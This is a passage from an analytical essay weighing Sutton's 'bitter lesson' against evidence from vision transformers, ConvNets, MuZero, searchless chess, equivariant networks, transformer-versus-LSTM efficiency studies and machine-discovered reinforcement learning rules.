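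This matches Sutton's four steps, one of which is that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Sutton compares two classes of method over decades, and a program in the more successful class can still contain plenty of human design, so the strong version of the objection fails.

But the long horizon makes the lesson difficult to test. If a program full of expert knowledge is ahead today, a defender can always say that the long run hasn't arrived. Nielsen, who found "ultimately" too vague, adds that even if Sutton is right, researchers learn nothing about whether to prefer domain knowledge, computation or a hybrid over the next five to ten years. A Hacker News reader made the same complaint about "most effective", which could refer to performance, the amount of data needed, flexibility or energy use. For example, a program full of expert knowledge might need far less data but be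 less accurate.

Li, in *Thoughts*, restates the lesson as "human knowledge keeps moving upstream, and the layers below get automated". In Li's account, scale has replaced human design of features but can't yet replace human design of architectures. This describes the history of computer vision well, but as a forecast it is nearly impossible to refute, because any human contribution still needed can count as upstream.

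People also use "the bitter lesson" for claims of very different strength. One Hacker News reader listed four of them:

1. General methods that scale will beat methods that don't.
2. The simplest such method will win in the end.
3. Neural networks will win.
4. Language models will reach human-level general intelligence with more resources alone.

Sutton's essay supports the first claim and perhaps some of the second. The reader suspected a motte-and-bailey argument, in which people advance the bold claim and retreat to the modest one when challenged. Rogers's soft and hard readings cover much of the same range. Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a case against the fourth claim as a case against the first.

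Sutton's choice of examples also favors his argument. Nielsen points to integer factorization, splitting a number into primes, where better algorithms based on human understanding had brought far more progress than Moore's law. He rejects the reply that factorization isn't AI, because he thinks it reserves the name "AI" for the problems that human understanding handles badly.

The lesson is still testable in principle. Its claims about the past can be checked, as the mixed record of Deep Blue shows, and a forecast can be tested once someone names a task, a measure and a date. In the July thread, rhaps0dy met part of this requirement by naming a design, writing that even convolutional networks seemed to be on the way out. Nielsen would keep the lesson as a heuristic and settle each case by experiment.

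### Learning without bias

A last reply is that every learner needs inductive bias, so Sutton can't have been asking for a learner without it. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, supports this. One version covers problems with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. It shows that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen examples right when its results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples.

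Three unseen emails with two possible labels each can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever a learner guesses, it gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under another three, and none right under the last. The average across the eight is one and a half out of three, the same as chance. A learner can do better than chance only if some labellings are more likely than others and its bias favours the likelier ones.

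Finding an inductive bias in AlphaZero therefore doesn't refute the Bitter Lesson, since every successful learner has one. But people often also conclude from the theorem that each problem needs a bias tailored to it. If that were true, somebody would have to supply knowledge of every new subject, and critics of the lesson would be largely right.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reject this conclusion. The theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings are noise. They show this using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data, however, contain patterns and compress well. A learner with a broad preference for simple patterns could therefore do well on many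 real problems without a separate bias for each.

In one experiment on convolution, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the assumptions built into convolution were wrong for these data. The network still performed well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of its solution came close to its actual error rate. This suggests that part of a convolutional network's contribution is a general preference for simplicity rather than anything specific to images. The experiment doesn't show that the image-specific part is useless on photographs.

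Language models' preference for simplicity doesn't come only from training data. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it. Untrained copies of its predecessor GPT-2, whose weights were random, also favoured simple, repetitive sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues also illustrate how little information an architecture contains. A nearly state-of-the-art image network can be written in 280 characters of code, although the code relies on a library that already includes operations such as convolution. They calculate that if a machine tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, its estimate of that model's error rate would very probably be off by less than 3.4 percentage points. They admit that testing so many models would be impractical. But if a search needs so few examples, the choice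 of an architecture doesn't have to depend on a person's knowledge of the subject.

They advise preferring soft biases to hard constraints such as weight sharing. In one example, they used a curve with many bends, which can fit complicated data but tends to follow the noise in a small dataset. They added a penalty that grew with the complexity of each term. The penalized curve did about as well as a simple curve when data were scarce and as a complex one when data were plentiful.

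A preference for simplicity still leaves the choice of architecture open. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does limited computation on each input, so it can't carry out many short, simple algorithms that would generalise well. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (November 2026) describes choosing an architecture or training method for a given dataset as still largely trial and error.

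## What happened when the designed parts were removed or found by machine

### Image recognition without convolution

Brooks predicted in 2019 that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn translation invariance for itself. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) came close to testing this by replacing convolution with the attention layers of a language model. Comparing every pixel with every other would have taken too much computation, since an image of 224×224 pixels has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. They instead cut each image into patches of 16×16 pixels, which gives 196 patches and about 38,000 pairs, and fed the patches to a transformer as if they were words. At the start of training, the network had no information about which patches were neighbours, so it had to learn the layout of the grid.

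On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, this Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. It caught up when the team trained it first on 14 million to 300 million images. The largest version then reached 88.55 per cent on ImageNet, against 87.54 per cent for a large convolutional network that had learned from the same 300 million images, and its initial training took about a quarter of the computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training procedure may explain part of that reduction. Even so, Brooks seems to have been wrong that a network without convolution would need more computation, though it did need far more data.

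The Vision Transformer still had some built-in assumptions about images. Cutting an image into square patches keeps nearby pixels together, and the network applies the same table of weights to every patch, which is a convolution whose filter moves 16 pixels at a time. But the design dropped most of the spatial structure, and giving the network each patch's two-dimensional position produced no significant gain. People also designed attention, so the experiment compared one human design with another.

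Convolutional networks then improved too. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that researchers had mostly studied separately, and its purely convolutional network competed well with the leading vision transformers. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) trained convolutional networks at a much larger scale, on about four billion images. The best one reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. Published vision transformers had scored between 90.2 and 90.45 per cent after an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the convolutional networks suited those chips particularly well and had more images to learn from.

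Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two "sensibly designed" networks. By "sensibly designed" they mean that a network can represent complicated functions and trains stably, neither of which requires knowledge of images. Their result doesn't fit Sutton's argument in one respect, because the third of his four steps suggests that convolution might hold the networks back, and it had only stopped giving an advantage. The remaining argument for transformers was the practical one that the same components can process both images and text.

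### Games without rules, and chess without search

AlphaZero's search depended on the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with learned predictions. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

1. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
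2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third estimates from a hidden state which moves are promising and how well the game will go.

MuZero is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards, so its hidden states don't have to resemble a board. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, searching with the learned model did about as well as searching with AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training. The same algorithm, with some different settings, also set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them.

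A little knowledge of the rules remained. MuZero was given the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the positions it simulated. For chess, the designers also extended the input from the last eight positions to the last hundred so that the network could predict draws correctly, a choice that relied on their knowledge of how chess games end in draws.

MuZero kept AlphaZero's convolutional design and Monte Carlo tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version without search on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They had also changed the learning objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search. After training with search, however, MuZero played Atari well with only one simulation per move, which amounts to playing the move the network rates highest before any search. Training had apparently stored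 much of the benefit of search in the network's weights.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how the chess engine Stockfish 16 judges moves. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish judge every legal move in each position. This gave 15.3 billion judgements, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without considering the opponent's possible replies.

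The transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points higher than an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, played both with and without tree search.

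| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's judgements | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, as used to make the training data | not tested | 2711 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

The ratings for AlphaZero and Leela without search use the better of two ways of playing with the network alone. Search added 440 points to Leela's rating and 478 to AlphaZero's, so each should score more than 90 per cent against its own version without search. These gains somewhat overstate the value of search, because both networks were trained for use with search rather than to play alone. The transformer was trained to play alone, but its rating was still 412 points below its teacher's. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap might take a better architecture or training method rather than even more scale,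 which is what Sutton's critics would expect.

The transformer also depended on search indirectly, because its teacher used search to produce each judgement. The strongest searchless chess network in 2026, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), comes from the Leela project and also depended on search indirectly. It learned by imitating how often a Monte Carlo tree search tried each move. The paper tries to improve on pure imitation, because copying a search is not quite the right training for playing without one. It uses the term "master" strength for such networks because their ratings vary so much with the opponents.

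The best engines still search while they play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the ratings above. Early versions of Stockfish, like Deep Blue, combined a handwritten evaluation with alpha-beta search. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) explains that this approach was limited by how well the people who wrote the evaluation understood chess. Stockfish's developers switched to a small neural network for judging positions but kept alpha-beta. Stockfish 16's network learned from the judgements of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics, so it also had some human help.

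Stockfish is therefore good evidence for Sutton on evaluation, where a learned function replaced the sort of chess knowledge he had in mind. It is weaker evidence for him on search, where human knowledge has lasted much better. AlphaZero's designers suspected that alpha-beta search would work badly with a learned evaluation, but the combination is now rated about 200 points above Leela's tree search.

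### Enforcing the symmetries of space

The critics' best case for built-in symmetries came from physics. Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, suspected that learning without them might take exponentially more data and computation. Rezende listed protein folding as one of the fields that such knowledge had helped.

But AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, does not enforce those symmetries. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) recounts that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in enforcing them, and neither did the team behind a 2023 model that generates the shapes of molecules. Both teams instead used data augmentation, which means training a network on transformed copies of its examples, such as the same molecule rotated. People still supply the knowledge that orientation doesn't matter,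 but they have moved it from the architecture to the training data, where the network can learn it approximately instead of having to obey it.

Brehmer and colleagues tested the alternatives on simulated objects that fall and collide. Each scene contained three to ten rigid objects, and the network had to predict where they would be a moment later. One network was an ordinary transformer. The other was a transformer whose predictions automatically shifted, rotated or reflected along with the scene. At every computing budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, the network with built-in symmetry had about half the error. The fitted curves, with C for the number of operations, were

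ordinary: error ≈ 1.03 / C^0.268

symmetric: error ≈ 0.14 / C^0.236

The ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times the computation to halve its error, according to the first formula. The exponents are so close that the difference could be noise, so the symmetry seems to have given a fixed advantage. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's force fields, by contrast, the exponent itself depended on the architecture. The curves would cross at about 10^27 operations if the formulas were taken literally, but that is a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment.

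The symmetric network's advantage could also be smaller in practice. Two models with the same nominal number of operations sometimes differed as much as tenfold in actual training time, partly because the software for the symmetric network was less efficient. With little data, the symmetric network's advantage was much larger, but the ordinary transformer could catch up through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the examples, if it went over the data thousands of times.

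The ordinary transformer also had knowledge about the problem built in. Both networks confined half of their attention to parts of the same object, and both produced a single movement for each object so that it kept its shape. In early trials, building in this rigidity improved the predictions substantially. The study covers only one task, and its largest compute budget was about a millionth of what the biggest language models of 2024 used. It is still decent evidence that exact knowledge about a problem can remain useful through a thousandfold increase in computation, although AlphaFold 3 shows that builders of large systems can do without it.

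### How much the transformer contributed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the value of design in language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if a transformer needs a tenth of the computation an LSTM needs to predict text equally well.

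In experiments on small models, with roughly 1.6 million to 29 million weights, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's error fell faster as computation grew, so its advantage widened. Improvements to the transformer after 2017, such as better ways of representing word order, made much less difference, and their benefit hardly changed with scale.

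Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations. On that estimate, all the innovations they counted made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM, and the move to transformers accounted for a factor of 352. Since gains multiply, its share is a ratio of logarithms:

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.72

The move to transformers accounted for about 72 per cent of the gain, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for another 16 per cent. At 10^16 operations, by contrast, the total gain might have been only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement from a decade of Moore's law.

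The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the large numbers come from extrapolating results on tiny models across several orders of magnitude and are sensitive to how steeply the LSTM improves. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, which could exaggerate the difference.

Critics can fairly say that a human design, the transformer, made computation hundreds of times more effective than it was with the older LSTM. But the transformer dropped the LSTM's assumption that a network should take in words one after another, rather than adding knowledge of language, and its advantage was small until there was a lot of computation to use. That makes it close to what Sutton means by a general method.

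Since then, better training data may have contributed more than better architectures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At their largest budget of 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made it about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains. The comparison starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the earlier switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important change.

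Patel and Han think efficiency may understate what the newer recipes achieved, because many of them made very large training runs possible. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models, which can absorb more low-quality text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most measured software progress might come from better data, and much of the rest from a handful of changes that help at large scale. If that is right, human effort has gone more into choosing training data than into redesigning attention, which supports Rogers's objection about data more than the objection about architecture.

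### Learning rules found by machine

If researchers should build in only meta-methods, as Sutton advises, the obvious next step is to have a machine find the learning method as well. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, did this for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards. Normally a researcher writes an equation, the update rule, that determines how the agent should change after each experience. In their system, DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, takes the place of the equation. The search for a good rule goes as follows:

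1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it gives the agents useless instructions.
2. Many agents learn at the same time in different environments, all following the meta-network's current rule.
3. The system measures how well the agents perform, and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance.
4. It makes that change, and the agents continue learning under the new rule.

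The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody assigned. In existing methods, a researcher decides what an output represents, such as the value of a move. Here the meta-network determined how the extra outputs were used, and some came to signal large rewards ahead or how varied the agent's future choices would be.

A rule discovered on the 57 Atari games also worked on two other groups of environments that had not been used to discover it. A second rule, discovered on the Atari games and those environments together, was tested on new games, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Across several benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best human-designed ones. They improved as the researchers added experience and increased the number and variety of environments, which is consistent with Sutton's argument.

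Oh and colleagues still chose the environments, the measure of success, and the general form of the agents and the meta-network. They also devised the gradient method that improved the update rule and did much engineering to fit the calculations into memory. The machine found the content of the rule, which experts had previously worked out by trial and error. This undercuts the idea that someone must design each part of a learning system by hand, but it does not show that a machine can find those parts without a system designed by people.

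It was also unclear in 2025 which way of finding algorithms works best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between approaches, even as the field was growing.

Language models can now help search for algorithms. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested the resulting programs at chess. Tree search strengthened both an evolved heuristic for judging positions and a neural network trained with PPO, a standard method that people designed. When both used search, the network scored on average between 9 and 19 per cent against the heuristic. Even with search, the network was far weaker than Stockfish, an engine that people have refined for years, and drew at most about one game in 200 against it.

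Automated discovery should be easiest where a machine can test ideas with little compute. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data were of this kind, since an automated researcher could train models on different selections of text and compare them. Architectures may be harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in a small experiment, and that some designs might do worse at small scale and better at large scale. An automated search that ranked candidates by quick tests on small models would discard those designs, as would a human researcher with the same amount of compute.
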